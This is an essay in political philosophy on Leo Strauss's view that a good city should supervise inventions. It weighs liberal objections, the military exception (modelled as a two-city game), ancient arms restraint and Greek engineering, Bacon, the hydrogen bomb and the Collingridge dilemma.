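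In an interview for the magazine *Public Discourse*, Leman and Burns discuss Strauss's account of where the liberal position came from. Burns explains that Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, thought there was no highest good for people to pursue, because their opinions about what is good differ and even change from moment to moment. Hobbes turned instead to the means of getting whatever one happens to want, which he called power. Burns compares power in this sense to money, which nobody can have enough of because nobody knows what they will spend it on. Strauss traced the liberal distinction between state and society to this shift from ends to means. Rabieh (2023), in *Burns on Strauss's Liberating Liberal Education*, summarises the result as the rise of technology to "the ultimate political aim", since a community that has stopped asking how to live can still agree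 that it wants more power.

This suggests a reply to the liberal. A state that admits every invention also ends up with a particular way of life, in which making and spending money have a large place, without asking its citizens whether they want it. Burns makes a similar complaint about the "open society", which he thinks is closed to any claim that nature or God limits what is permissible.

Liberals can accept the reply's point that every policy on inventions affects ways of life. Their usual claim is about the reasons a state may give for using force. A state can decline to justify its laws by a contested idea of virtue while knowing that those laws will help some ways of life and hurt others. A sect that loses members because cheap theatres open next door has suffered a real loss, but no official has told its members that their religion is false. So even if Strauss's account is correct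 as history, it does not give the magistrates the right to ban the dye in the name of modesty.

A city that supervised invention would also have to decide whose idea of virtue to use. In *Commentary*, written for a symposium on Burns's book, Chacón objects that rights took their present form through social and political struggles, not through great thinkers "debating across the ages". If it were up to Locke, he says, poor children would still have to work from the age of three. He credits the equal protection of the law to ordinary people such as abolitionists and suffragists. In *Author's Response*, Burns accepts that he may have neglected this point, but insists that the institutions also depended on philosophers who persuaded people to create them.

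Chacón was not writing about inventions, but his point raises a problem for a supervisor who judges them by their effect on character. The supervisor has to use the city's current idea of good character. If the city thinks women should be silent in public, a cheap printing press used for women's pamphlets would look to the supervisor like a corrupting influence.

A defender can adopt the narrower premise that nearly everyone, whatever their religion, has some use for self-control, concentration and the habit of keeping promises, and that a self-governing people needs these traits. Liberal states already act on this premise when they make children go to school or restrict gambling. A city could screen inventions for damage to these few traits without taking sides on modesty or how magistrates should dress. Such screening would cover far fewer inventions than the classical thinkers Strauss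 describes had in mind, but I guess it would cover most of the cases a modern public would accept.

### Whether stable habits hold character together

The premise that character depends on stable habits has wider support. Burns says that Strauss greatly admired Edmund Burke's politics, which began from what was old and particular, and most conservatives would agree with both men. But a stable habit can be a bad one, and owning slaves was a very stable habit in Greek cities. When Leman asks whether Strauss had too rosy a view of Plato's Greece, Burns answers that Strauss was quite aware of the ugliness of slavery and wanted to recover the classical understanding of morality, not Greek political practice. That defends Strauss, but it also means that a defender of supervision cannot justify protecting a custom by its age alone.

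A second difficulty is that industrial societies have replaced most of their tools several times, yet their members still mostly keep promises and obey the law. Perhaps character needs stability only in a few practices, such as how parents bring up small children, and can survive any amount of change in tools.

Burns answers that liberalism has always worked against traditional ways of life while relying on them to form character. On this view, modern people are decent because of traditions they inherited, and their present decency is no evidence that it will last. That could be true, but it is hard to test, because a defender can credit whatever goes well to the old traditions and blame whatever goes badly on their loss. To test it, a defender would have to predict which habits will decay, and roughly when.

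It is also unclear how much of the decay comes from inventions. In his reply to the symposium, Burns blames modern nihilism, the belief that nothing is really worth serving, on "commerce and technology" and on the view that we can learn nothing about values from science. But he also cites Strauss, who attributed the loss of authoritative traditions to an earlier generation of teachers' belief in a purely rational society. Supervising inventions would not change what teachers believe, so if ideas did most of the damage, it would address only a lesser cause.

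### Whether distrust of politics should extend to technology

Strauss accused conservatives of inconsistency when they defend old customs and also welcome new industries. The 2023 review *Leo Strauss on Liberalism and Nihilism*, published in the journal *Pietas*, describes their choice as one between supervising technology to maintain reverence for established laws and customs, as the classics did, and welcoming invention and expecting state and society to adjust to it, as the moderns do. A free-market conservative seems to want to preserve customs while accepting changes to everything around them.

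Such a conservative has at least two replies. One is that people adopt inventions piecemeal. A family can try the new cloth and go back to the old, while its neighbours never try it, but a new law binds everybody on the same day. Aristotle's own contrast between law and the arts supports this reply, since he thought laws depend on the habit of obedience in a way that medicine does not.

But piecemeal change can still leave people without a choice. When a village gets piped water, each household can in principle keep using the well. Once most have stopped, though, the daily meeting there ends, and a household that still carries buckets cannot bring it back. No one voted to end the meeting. We can reasonably ask a conservative who would have opposed a law against gathering at the well why the village should not at least have discussed the pipes.

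The other reply is harder for Strauss to meet. People distrust political change for different reasons. Some think that customs are fragile, and they should worry about anything that disturbs customs, including inventions such as pipes. Others think that governments know too little to redesign a society. They would think a city also knows too little to decide which inventions its members may use, so to be consistent they must distrust supervision. Burke's admirers give each of these reasons at different times, and Strauss's remark that one cannot distrust political change without distrusting technological change is true of them only when they argue that customs are fragile.

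The premise must also be limited to some inventions, since a better plough handle changes nobody's way of life. This limit weakens the case for distrusting inventions in general, but it does little to weaken the case for screening, which is meant to distinguish inventions like the plough handle from those like the pipes.

### What inventors and buyers leave out

Plato's Thamus discounts what inventors say about their own work because they are too fond of it. He says nothing about buyers, and a modern defender of supervision can improve on his argument by borrowing from economics. Suppose the dyer's town has 1,000 households, cheap blue cloth is worth ten drachmas to each, and every household that starts wearing blue slightly weakens respect for the magistrates, at a cost of three hundredths of a drachma to each household in town. A household deciding whether to buy compares a gain of ten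 drachmas with a loss of three hundredths, so it buys. Once all 1,000 have bought, each has gained ten drachmas and lost thirty.

None of these buyers is foolish or wicked. No single buyer could have saved the custom by staying away from the shop, but together they could save it through a law or an enforceable agreement. This is the best case for the premise because it doesn't assume that ordinary people have poor judgement.

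People sometimes weigh such effects without a law. Parents in the same school can agree to keep a device from their children, and some religious communities refuse whole classes of machines. These arrangements work best in small groups whose members know one another, so they may not help a large city much, but they show that there are options besides leaving the decision to the market or giving it to the government.

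The figure of thirty drachmas is a more serious problem, because it assumes that the households value respect for the magistrates. A family whom the magistrates have cheated may count the loss of that respect as a gain. People's opinions also change after they adopt an invention. Ten years later the whole town may think that reserving a colour for officials was ridiculous. A defender of the old custom will say that the dye has corrupted the town, while a liberal will say that the town has learned something. The arithmetic cannot settle this disagreement, so the argument about buyers depends on the argument about what a good character is.

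### Abundance

All these objections come from people who doubt some part of the classical view of virtue. Strauss himself set out another, which one can raise while accepting the classical view of both virtue and justice. It appears in his 1954 Walgreen lectures, an early version of *Thoughts on Machiavelli* that the journal *Interpretation* published in 2020.

Strauss begins from the classical view that only truly educated people, with experience of noble and beautiful things, ought to rule. Ordinary people cannot become educated in this way without a good upbringing from birth. That upbringing requires leisure for both parents and children, and leisure requires a fair amount of wealth. But wealth does not go to those who deserve it, so a city ruled by its educated class will be ruled by people who happened to have rich parents. Strauss says that Plato and Aristotle saw this injustice as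 clearly as anyone does now. They accepted it because the only alternative they considered was perpetual revolution. They did not consider giving everybody the same good upbringing, because they "took for granted an economy of scarcity".

The *Pietas* reviewer is blunter, describing a multitude "arbitrarily confined to a life of slavish labor" so that a ruling class can have leisure. If machines can do that labour, the classics' own principles seem to require the machines. Everyone could have the upbringing that Plato and Aristotle thought a ruler needed, and the old excuse for privilege would disappear. A just city would then seek the self-moving shuttles that Aristotle mentioned only as an impossibility.

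Strauss replied that any increase in productivity "means necessarily also increase of destructivity". There is a good deal of truth in this, since factories make both fertiliser and explosives from ammonia, and an engine that pulls a plough can pull a gun. The benefits and harms also accumulate differently, because a good harvest feeds people for a year while a large enough disaster is permanent. If new weapons brought a one in a thousand chance each year of ending civilisation, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century and roughly a 50 per cent chance of surviving seven.

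But "necessarily" is too strong. Crop rotation and spectacles have made people more productive without adding much to their power to destroy. Where productive and destructive power do rise together, one still has to compare them. A society that has escaped famine is probably better off even if it has also acquired dynamite, but it may not be if it has acquired the hydrogen bomb. Strauss's reply is a good reason to closely examine inventions that give people power over large amounts of energy or matter, but a weak reason to prefer scarcity.

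His interpreters offer a different reply, that plenty does not lead to education. Burns writes that mass democracy needs an education that "broadens and deepens" the soul, but that its economy of plenty threatens to destroy that education. According to the *Pietas* reviewer, modern politics brings a commercial elite to power, the spirit of acquisition spreads through the whole society, and few people, even among the elite, learn to embrace leisure. Strauss called the outcome an interplay of "mass taste" with efficient but unprincipled technique.

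The evidence for this claim about how people use free time is mixed. Many people spend it on more shopping. Yet modern universities, including those where Strauss taught, have offered Plato to far more students than any landed gentry had members. Whether those students are "truly educated" in his sense is open to dispute, but most of them would have had no chance at such an education under scarcity.

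A defender might add that plenty would leave nobody with any need for courage or self-restraint. Aristotle thought nearly the opposite, saying in the *Politics* that people who enjoy every blessing need justice and moderation more than anyone, since comfort tends to make them insolent. On his view, abundance makes moral education more important, which is a reason to provide that education along with the machines.

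So the abundance objection defeats only a general distrust of invention. A city could accept it completely and still examine inventions one at a time, encouraging those that free people from drudgery and refusing those that mainly add destructive power. It would have to watch its judges, because people who already have leisure lose least when the city refuses a labour-saving machine. Strauss did not claim to have fully answered the objection. He told his audience that people were "no longer so certain" that they had chosen wisely in departing from the classics' attitude toward technology.

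### What Strauss himself recommended

In the same lectures, Strauss said he believed the classical position was "as irrefutable as it has always been". But the political advice that Burns finds in his work, which Burns calls modest, does not mention inventions. Strauss wanted citizens to stay loyal to liberal constitutional democracy, and he hoped that an "aristocracy within democracy" would improve its tone. Members of this aristocracy would study the great books and take their own religious traditions seriously, but they would have no special legal power.

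Burns's reviewers doubt that this plan is modest or sufficient. Shell, in *Commentary*, asks how a plan for an aristocracy can be modest in a regime whose basic principle is the equality of all, and whether a group that sets the direction of a democracy can stay out of its politics. Burns replies that nothing in principle prevents it, and that America's Protestant industrial elite once set the tone in this way. Shell also points out that Strauss's remedy relies on religious traditions that, by his own account, the public no longer trusts.

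The *Pietas* reviewer makes the opposite complaint, that Strauss and Burns describe a civilisation in serious danger and then recommend reading as the remedy. The reviewer calls this a good start but insufficient, and wants a "politically shrewd counter-elite" that will fight for influence. Lutz notes in *Introduction* that few people agree on what Strauss thought of liberalism. Some consider him its determined enemy, while others think he saw liberal democracy as a modern approximation of the best classical regime.

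Burns's reading fits the passage in *Thoughts on Machiavelli* better than it may seem to. Strauss gave the supervision of inventions to a good and wise city, and he did not think a modern mass democracy was one. Someone can believe that such a city ought to supervise inventions but that no existing government should have the power. In the interview, Burns concludes only that technology is not an "unmitigated blessing". He notes that modern science increases people's power without increasing their knowledge of what to do with it, and that Strauss held this view before the atomic bomb made it obvious. Most liberals could agree with all of that, and it is a much weaker claim than that a government should suppress an invention.

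### Present-day versions

Some recent writers, such as the American political theorist Patrick Deneen, have applied the argument further than Strauss did. In a central chapter of *Why Liberalism Failed* (2018), on technology and the loss of liberty, Deneen contrasts an older idea of liberty, governing one's own appetites, with the modern freedom to do as one likes. He thinks modern technology serves the second at the expense of the first. He admires the Amish, who ask whether a device will strengthen their community before they accept it. Deneen agrees with the classics as Strauss reads them about character and habit, but the community he has in mind is much smaller than a modern state. Members who disagree about the good life can leave it, which makes the liberal objection less pressing.

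Some opponents of modern technology make a different argument from the classical one. Burns distinguishes Strauss from the deep ecologists, environmental thinkers who hold that the ecological crisis has no technical solution because human beings and their technology are the problem. They object to technology on behalf of nature, whereas a classical city would be concerned with its citizens and would accept a dam that benefited them.

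Other writers start from Aristotle and reach more liberal conclusions. *The Lyceum Project* is a 2024 white paper on the ethics of artificial intelligence by Josiah Ober, a historian of Greek political thought, and the philosopher John Tasioulas. They keep Aristotle's idea that human beings flourish by using their capacities for reason and for living together, but reject his exclusion of women and slaves. They therefore judge an AI system by whether it helps people exercise those capacities or exercises them in people's place. In a similar spirit, the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit Brendan McCord founded in 2024, funds AI projects meant to strengthen their users' independence of mind.

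Ober and Tasioulas share the classical premise that a community should care how its members live. They disagree with the classical thinkers, as Strauss reads them, about who should decide, because they count taking part in self-government as one of the activities in which people flourish. If they are right, a city that left every decision about inventions to a few wise supervisors would deprive its other citizens of part of the good life that supervision was supposed to protect.

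## Why war is the exception, and what science changed

A city that refuses an invention cannot make its neighbours refuse it too. With most inventions this hardly matters. If cheap blue cloth makes a neighbouring city vain, the city that kept its old dye loses only some trade. But if the neighbour builds an engine that breaks walls, the city that refused to build one may lose its independence, and with it the way of life it was trying to protect.

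In *Thoughts on Machiavelli*, Strauss writes that the classics had to accept encouraging inventions that serve the art of war, because a city must be able to defend itself. A good city therefore has to adapt to worse cities, which want wealth or comfort and supervise nothing. In this respect, he says, "the bad impose their law on the good". Strauss thinks this is the only point on which Machiavelli's criticism of the classics has a foundation. Machiavelli had taught that a man who insists on being good among so many who are not will come to ruin.

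A city that encourages new weapons, rather than just permitting them, needs money, workshops and people whose job is to think of improvements. Those people will not think only about war. A smith who learns to forge a better catapult bolt can probably forge a better axle. Even a narrow exception for weapons therefore makes more work for whoever supervises other inventions.

### Aristotle's walls and the Corinthians' warning

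The clearest ancient support for Strauss comes from Plato's *Laws*, where the Athenian speaker sides with the Spartans, who had no city walls. He would leave a city unwalled because people who can retreat behind a wall lose the habit of facing an enemy. He objects to a military technology because of its effect on character, as a city that supervised inventions might.

Aristotle rejects the objection in the seventh book of the *Politics*. He calls those who hold it out of date and says that events have refuted the cities that took pride in having no walls. He probably means Sparta, whose territory a Theban army invaded in 370 BC. He agrees that it takes little courage to hide from an enemy of similar strength, but says that besiegers may be too strong for any human courage to resist, especially now that siege engines are so good. He compares leaving a city unwalled to leaving a house unwalled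 for fear that the people inside will become cowards. Only a walled city can choose whether to fight in the open. He argues that defenders should use every known device and "devise and invent others", because attackers look for every advantage and nobody even thinks of attacking people who are well prepared.

As Strauss says, Aristotle accepts that what his city must build depends on the enemy's technique. But Aristotle is discussing walls and the devices that protect them, and he does not tell the city to build better siege engines than its neighbours. Nor does he assume that war favours whatever is newest. In the same chapter, he recommends Hippodamus's new straight streets for only some quarters, because the old tangle of lanes made it harder for attackers to find their way in. Strauss goes further than this chapter when he extends the exception to military inventions in general.

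The Corinthians went further still when, shortly before the Peloponnesian War, their envoys urged the Spartans to fight Athens. In Jeremy Mynott's translation, reproduced in Laudator Temporis Acti's *Two Very Different National Characters* (2021), they call the Athenians "natural innovators" and tell the Spartans that their own instinct is to keep things as they are. In Richard Crawley's translation of Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914), they conclude that improvements always prevail in politics, as in any art. They accept that fixed customs may be best for a community that nobody disturbs, but argue that people who constantly have to act must constantly improve their methods.

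D'Angour, in the passage on laudator temporis acti, compares this speech with Aristotle's chapter on changing the laws. Aristotle calls the parallel between law and the arts false, whereas the Corinthians rely on it. They want the Spartans to become quicker and less cautious in general, not just to adopt a particular weapon. If they are right, war puts pressure on a community to change not only its weapons but also the settled habits that supervision is supposed to protect.

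The envoys wanted a war and had every reason to alarm their hosts. Still, after decades in which Athens had controlled the sea, Sparta finally won that war in 404 BC with a fleet paid for largely with Persian money. Xenophon later complained that Spartans who had once been afraid to be found with gold now boasted of owning it, and that their leading men wanted to govern cities abroad. Sparta had won by taking up naval warfare, Athens's strength, and Xenophon describes a changed city, though he does not blame the ships for the change.

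### Two cities and one weapon

A simple game shows when Strauss's conclusion holds. Two cities, A and B, each decide whether to develop a new siege engine, and neither learns the other's choice until it is too late to change its own. Higher numbers are better outcomes.

| | B restrains itself | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A develops | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

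If B leaves the engine alone, A gets 4 by developing it and 3 by leaving it alone. If B develops it, A gets 1 by developing it too and 0 by leaving it alone. A does better by developing it whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore develop it and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had left it alone.

The problem is worse than Strauss's language suggests, because it arises even if neither city is wicked. The 4 might stand for conquest, but it might just as well stand for security. If only one city is wicked, both still develop. Suppose A has no wish to rule anyone, so having the only engine is worth just 2 to it. A would now restrain itself if B did, but B is still tempted by the 4 and will develop. A knows this and develops too, because 1 is better than 0, so in this version the bad city really does impose its law on the good one.

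Restraint in the original game needs enforcement. A penalty of more than 1 for developing would be enough if it were certain, but if only one offender in four gets caught, it has to be more than 4. No authority stood above the Greek cities to impose it, but they could punish each other if they faced the same choice every year. Suppose A restrains itself until B develops, and then develops every year after that. By cheating, B gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, so it will keep the bargain as long as it values each year at least a third as much as the year before. This works only if A survives the first year, so the threat of retaliation fails against an engine that can take a city in a month.

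The game changes if the invention endangers the city that makes it. Suppose a city that develops alone gets 2 instead of 4. If a city expects its neighbour to show restraint, it now does better to do the same, getting 3 rather than 2. If it expects its neighbour to develop, it still does better to develop, getting 1 rather than 0. Mutual restraint is now stable, as is mutual development, because neither city gains by changing course alone. Which outcome they reach depends on trust. With these numbers, a city should restrain itself if it thinks its neighbour is more likely than not to do so. The more an invention endangers its maker, the less trust the cities need. If a lone developer gets 0, a city should restrain itself if it thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that its neighbour will.

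A very dangerous invention should also lower the payoff of 1 that each city gets when both develop it. If that payoff falls below 0 while a lone developer still gets 2, restraint is the better choice whatever the neighbour does, and the city needs no exception for that weapon.

A weapon fits the original game if it works quickly, hurts only the enemy and is easy to build in secret. A catapult fits because its crew stands well out of reach and a few carpenters can build one in a barn. Weapons that drift or spread fit the second game better, because gas blows back when the wind turns and a plague spreads across borders. The poison from the dyer's vats is somewhere in between. The town could put it in an enemy's wells, but the town's own assassins could also get at any jar kept in the armoury.

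Trust depends partly on whether each city can see what the other is doing. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, compares a range of bans and concludes that they can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, but tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply in places that are hard to watch. He thinks the world was lucky that nuclear weapons need rare materials that are costly to refine, which is also why modern arms treaties can rely on inspectors. The cities must also agree about the danger. Engineers who believe that they alone can handle a weapon safely will rate as a 4 what their neighbours rate as a 2. Plato's Thamus similarly thought inventors were too fond of their inventions to judge them.

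### Agreeing not to use a weapon

The most obvious way to narrow the military exception is for cities to agree not to use certain weapons. Greek tradition has an early example in Chalcis and Eretria, neighbours on the island of Euboea that disputed the Lelantine plain between them. According to Strabo's *Geography* (Loeb edition, 1928), the two were generally on good terms, so they agreed in advance on the conditions under which they would fight. As evidence, Strabo cites a pillar in the sanctuary of Artemis at Amarynthus whose inscription forbade long-distance missiles.

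If this is accurate, two cities at war showed the restraint that the original game rules out. But Strabo wrote around the beginning of the first century AD, many centuries after the events. Bershadsky, in *Impossible Memories of the Lelantine War*, quotes an earlier verdict that nobody knows when, or even whether, the war took place, and she adds that we cannot date the ban or tell exactly what it covered. She suggests that young aristocrats from the two cities met on the plain in recurring ritual battles, re-enacting a mythical war as part of coming of age, usually without killing anyone. In her account, the winners got the pasture for their horses. She finds support in a poem by Archilochus, which predicts few bows and slings and much sword fighting in a battle involving the "lords of Euboea".

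If Bershadsky is right, the ban was closer to a rule in a sport than to an arms agreement. A side that brought slingers would have won the battle but lost the respect of the people it was trying to impress, so neither side was tempted to break the ban. The rule also suited the horse-owning families who governed both cities, since a shepherd with a sling could kill a knight. She thinks the battles ended in 506 BC, when Athens conquered Chalcis. Athens had not agreed to the ban, and two cities that give up a weapon against each other may still need it against a third, though nothing suggests that slings decided that war.

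In the *Persian Letters* (1721), Montesquieu uses two Persian friends travelling in Europe to consider whether all nations might agree to such a ban. One of them, Rhédi, writes from Venice that he has heard the invention of bombs alone took away the liberty of Europe's peoples. Townsmen would surrender a fortress at the first explosion, so princes stopped trusting them to guard it. This gave the princes an excuse to keep large regular armies, which they used to oppress their subjects. Rhédi fears that someone will eventually find a quicker way to destroy whole nations.

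Usbek replies from Paris that there is no need to worry, because the law of nations would soon prohibit any such deadly discovery and all nations would agree to bury it. He says princes have no interest in conquering by such means, because they should seek subjects rather than land. In terms of the game, he thinks a lone developer would get 2 rather than 4, since killing everyone would leave the conqueror with nobody to tax.

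That is a fair point about a weapon that has to be used, but a prince can also threaten to use it. Once he has shown that he can destroy a neighbouring city, it may surrender with all its taxpayers alive. Rhédi's example of bombs is harder for Usbek to answer, because they strengthened every prince against his own people. The princes had no reason to suppress the invention, and the townsmen who lost by it had no say in the law of nations.

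Usbek then weakens his own case by arguing that a kingdom which allowed only the arts needed for farming would become so poor and feeble that the smallest power could conquer it. If he is right, defense depends on dyers and goldsmiths as well as gunsmiths, because their trade pays for the army. A ruler who believed Usbek would hesitate to refuse any profitable invention, and the military exception would end most of the supervision it was only supposed to limit.

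### Encouraging only defence

A city could instead encourage only the arts of defence, which is all that Aristotle's chapter on walls strictly requires. The Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mozi, tried this in China during the Warring States period, when large states were conquering small ones. According to Sandberg, they tried to dissuade rulers from attacking other states. They also developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

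According to the book named after him, Mozi learned that the king of Chu was about to attack the small state of Song with new scaling ladders built by the engineer Gongshu Ban. Mozi walked for ten days to reach Chu and challenged Gongshu to a war game, using his belt as the city wall and small sticks as the machines. Gongshu tried nine attacks and ran out of devices while Mozi still had defences left. Gongshu then hinted that he knew another way to win. Mozi told the king that Gongshu meant killing Mozi, which would not help because three hundred of Mozi's disciples were already waiting on the walls of Song with his equipment. The king called off the attack.

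Mozi's followers may have embellished this story, but it shows how the method should work. Good defences might change the original game by raising the payoff of a city that restrains itself alone from 0 to 2, and lowering the payoff of the neighbour who develops the siege engine from 4 to 2. Each city then does better by restraining itself whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other. But the attacker has to know about the defences, and Mozi saved Song by showing his enemy what he could do.

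Defences also help aggressors. A city with strong walls needs fewer men to guard them and can send the rest to attack somebody else, so its neighbours may reasonably see new walls as a threat. Defenders must understand attack about as well as attackers do, and a disciple who has learned to stop nine kinds of assault can sell that knowledge to the other side.

Fortifications can also affect who rules. Aristotle says that a citadel suits an oligarchy or a monarchy, level ground suits a democracy, and several strongholds suit an aristocracy. A democracy that builds a citadel to protect itself therefore makes it easier for a would-be tyrant to take power. In China, the state of Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BC despite their defences, and it is hard to tell how much the Mohists delayed this.

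### Staying out of reach

The Corinthians conceded that fixed customs may suit a community that nobody disturbs, so a good city might seek isolation. Francis Bacon, the English philosopher and statesman, imagined such a place in *New Atlantis*, published after his death in 1626. European sailors lost in the Pacific come upon Bensalem, a rich and peaceful island that knows about the rest of the world but is unknown to it. VoegelinView's *On Technological Utopianism* argues that Bensalem's happiness depends on this isolation, so Europe could never copy it. At the end of the story, one visitor receives permission to publish what he has learned, so Bensalem will not stay hidden.

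Bensalem welcomes inventions, but isolation would be just as useful to a city that refused most of them. However, a city can stay hidden only if everyone else goes without better ships, and it cannot supervise other people's shipyards. Plato's Athenian thought that even closing the border was impossible.

A city that cannot hide from its neighbours could try to bring them all under one state. VoegelinView finds a hint of this in the title of Bacon's *New Atlantis*, since the old Atlantis of Plato's story nearly conquered the world, and happiness that depends on isolation could return only if there were no other nations. A world state would end the rivalry between cities, but Strauss feared that it would be a tyranny from which nobody could escape. In a passage that Burns quotes, Strauss also says that a world state presupposes unsupervised technology, so a good city would have to give up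 supervising technology before it could take this course.

### Strauss's reply and Plato's floods

Later in the same passage of *Thoughts on Machiavelli*, Strauss gives a different answer to the problem of war. He suggests that using science to produce inventions makes the good city impossible, but that inventions as such do not. He seems to mean that craftsmen working by trial and error improve weapons slowly enough for a city to adjust, whereas a science of nature applied to weapons has no obvious stopping point. He says the classics did not fear this because they believed that science is by its nature theoretical and expected natural catastrophes to destroy the arts from time to time.

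In the third book of Plato's *Laws*, the Athenian says that floods, plagues and other disasters have repeatedly destroyed most of the human race. After a great flood, the only survivors are herdsmen in the hills, who know little of the arts, and least of all the contrivances that city people use against one another. Their few tools soon wear out. The mines are under water, so they cannot make more until somebody rediscovers metalworking, which takes many generations. Meanwhile, war and civil strife also disappear. The Athenian thinks these disasters explain why so many inventions are recent. He asks how anyone could have invented anything new if cities had lasted undisturbed through all that time.

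The flood disarms everyone at once, so no one has to trust anyone else to disarm. But the Athenian brings it up to explain where governments came from. He does not present it as a remedy for dangerous weapons, though Strauss later saw the catastrophes as a kindness of nature.

Catastrophes are also an unreliable limit, since the next one has to strike before the dangerous weapon is developed. People began working bronze roughly 5,000 years before they built an atomic bomb. If catastrophes strike at random and on average once in 1,000 years, a civilisation has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting from bronze to the bomb without one. If they strike once in 10,000 years, the chance is about 60 per cent. The Athenian's own claims support the longer interval, at least for Egypt, because he believed that the Egyptians had kept the same rules for painting for 10,000 years. Strauss himself thought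 that the experience of recent centuries had made it impossible to believe in such catastrophes.

### Geometry and the catapult

The other limit is harder to assess because Strauss describes it in two ways. In one passage that Burns quotes, Strauss says that Aristotle failed to imagine a world state partly because he was "absolutely certain" that science is theoretical by nature. Yet in the essay on Xenophon's *Hiero*, Strauss says that the classics knew science could conquer nature and rejected this as "unnatural". A city would have nothing to fear from science that could not produce inventions. But if science could produce them and the classics thought that it should not, then only restraint kept it useless, and an enemy might be less restrained.

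Aristotle's chapter on walls is a little hard to reconcile with the first version. In Benjamin Jowett's translation, Aristotle tells defenders to "devise and invent" new means of protection, while in William Ellis's he tells them to use such new ones "as philosophy can invent". The Greek verb, *philosophein*, may mean only that the defenders should think hard about the problem, so this is slight evidence that Aristotle expected science to help them. But he at least saw nothing wrong with using the word for military invention.

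The work of Greek engineers is better evidence. In 399 BC, Dionysius, the tyrant of Syracuse, gathered craftsmen from many places to prepare for war with Carthage and offered them high wages and prizes. The ancient historian Diodorus says they invented the catapult. This fits Strauss's remark that the classics might have favoured inventions under a tyranny.

By the third century BC, engineers in Alexandria were using mathematics as well. Philo of Byzantium, who wrote a manual on artillery, reports that kings paid for the trials that led the engineers to a general rule for stone-throwers. To find the right diameter for the hole that held the twisted cord, a builder multiplied the weight of the stone in minas by 100, took the cube root and added a tenth of the result, which gave the diameter in finger-breadths. A stone of 10 minas, a little over four kilograms, needed a hole 11 fingers wide,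 and a stone eight times as heavy needed one twice as wide. Builders then sized the other parts of the machine from this diameter. Cube roots are difficult to find with Greek methods, but geometers had already worked for its own sake on an equivalent problem, how to double the volume of a cube, and their work was now useful to an army.

The most famous case is Archimedes. When the Romans besieged Syracuse in 213 BC, his stone-throwers and the cranes that lifted ships out of the water kept them out for months. The Romans took the city the following year, after finding a badly guarded stretch of wall. Plutarch, who wrote about three centuries later, says that Archimedes considered engineering vulgar and had built machines only because King Hiero urged him to turn his geometry to practical use. Plutarch admired Plato and may have been describing the geometer he wanted Archimedes to be. But if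 Plutarch was right, Archimedes built the machines even though he held the classical opinion of science.

This is a problem for Strauss's reply, because he wants to blame the use of science and excuse military invention. War was a large part of why rulers in Syracuse and Alexandria put science to use at all. A city that accepts the military exception and has a geometer will ask him for help when an enemy attacks.

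The ancient record also supports Strauss to some extent. These engineers were few, and they depended on the interest of particular kings. Twisted sinew and hair still powered their best artillery. As far as we know, none of them proposed studying the whole of nature to gain power over it.

### Bacon's aim and the hydrogen bomb

Bacon did propose this. He gave Bensalem a college of scientists whose purpose, as VoegelinView quotes it, includes enlarging the bounds of human empire "to the effecting of all things possible". Like Hippodamus, he wanted the state to honour inventors, and in Parliament he supported patents to encourage them. On the old view, the goal of science was to discover why things happen. For Bacon, such a discovery was also a means of making them happen, so the limit that Strauss attributes to the classics disappeared.

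Bacon knew this was dangerous. VoegelinView describes how he retold the myth of Daedalus, the craftsman whose device let the queen of Crete satisfy her lust for a bull. She gave birth to the Minotaur, so King Minos needed Daedalus to build a labyrinth to hold it. When somebody later needed a way through the labyrinth, Daedalus supplied that too. Minos, who stands for law, came to depend on a craftsman who would work for anyone who paid. Each invention created a need for another without any pressure from a foreign enemy, so a city could become dependent in the same way in peacetime.

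Bacon's aim does not explain every invention that a good city had reason to fear. Chinese alchemists discovered gunpowder centuries before he was born, and Bacon thought people had found it largely by chance. If Rhédi was right about what bombs did to the liberty of European towns, inventions that came from craft and luck could do great damage without a new science.

But craft and luck would not have produced a hydrogen bomb, which depends on a detailed theory of the atomic nucleus. The United States tested one at Bikini Atoll in March 1954, the year Strauss voiced his doubts about technology in the Walgreen lectures. The designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Fallout reached inhabited islands, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

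A weapon this dangerous to its makers ought to fit the second game, in which two cities can both hold back if they trust each other. The American and Soviet governments did not trust each other, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb in 1955. A country that studied physics only for the sake of understanding would have been like an unwalled city facing siege engines. Rivals would therefore have to agree to restore the classical view of science, and each would have to believe that the others were keeping the agreement.

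## Whether the effects of an invention can be foreseen and its arrival prevented

Even a city with no rivals must be able to tell which inventions to refuse and to keep out the ones it refuses. Anyone who claims that a community can judge what inventors and buyers overlook assumes that it can do the first, and usually the second.

### Early control and late knowledge

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a society can easily redirect a young technology but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. He adds, in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". In the dyer's town, the magistrates could close the first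 vat over one dyer's objection, but nobody has fallen ill yet. Ten years later the physicians know what the residue does, but closing the vats would take away half the town's living.

Despite the dilemma, a city that cannot foresee an invention's effects may still have good reason to refuse it, if the worst case is bad enough and permanent. Suppose the dye is worth 1,000 drachmas to the town if it is harmless, but the magistrates think there is a one in twenty chance that it is harmful, in which case the damage and the cost of closing the trade will come to 10,000. Refusing the dye now gives up 950 drachmas on average and saves 500, so they should let the dyer carry on. But if the residue might ruin the river for good, at a cost of 100,000, refusing saves 5,000 on average, and they should refuse even though the dye is probably harmless.

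A probability such as one in twenty has to be estimated by someone, however. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, the economist Matt Clancy (2024) weighed the benefits of faster science against the danger of engineered viruses. He took his estimates of the danger from a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. About half were specialists, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a good record on short-term questions. They debated in groups, read one another's reasoning and typically spent dozens of hours on the task. Afterwards, the median superforecaster gave a 4 per cent chance that by 2100 an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years, while the median specialist gave about 10 per cent.

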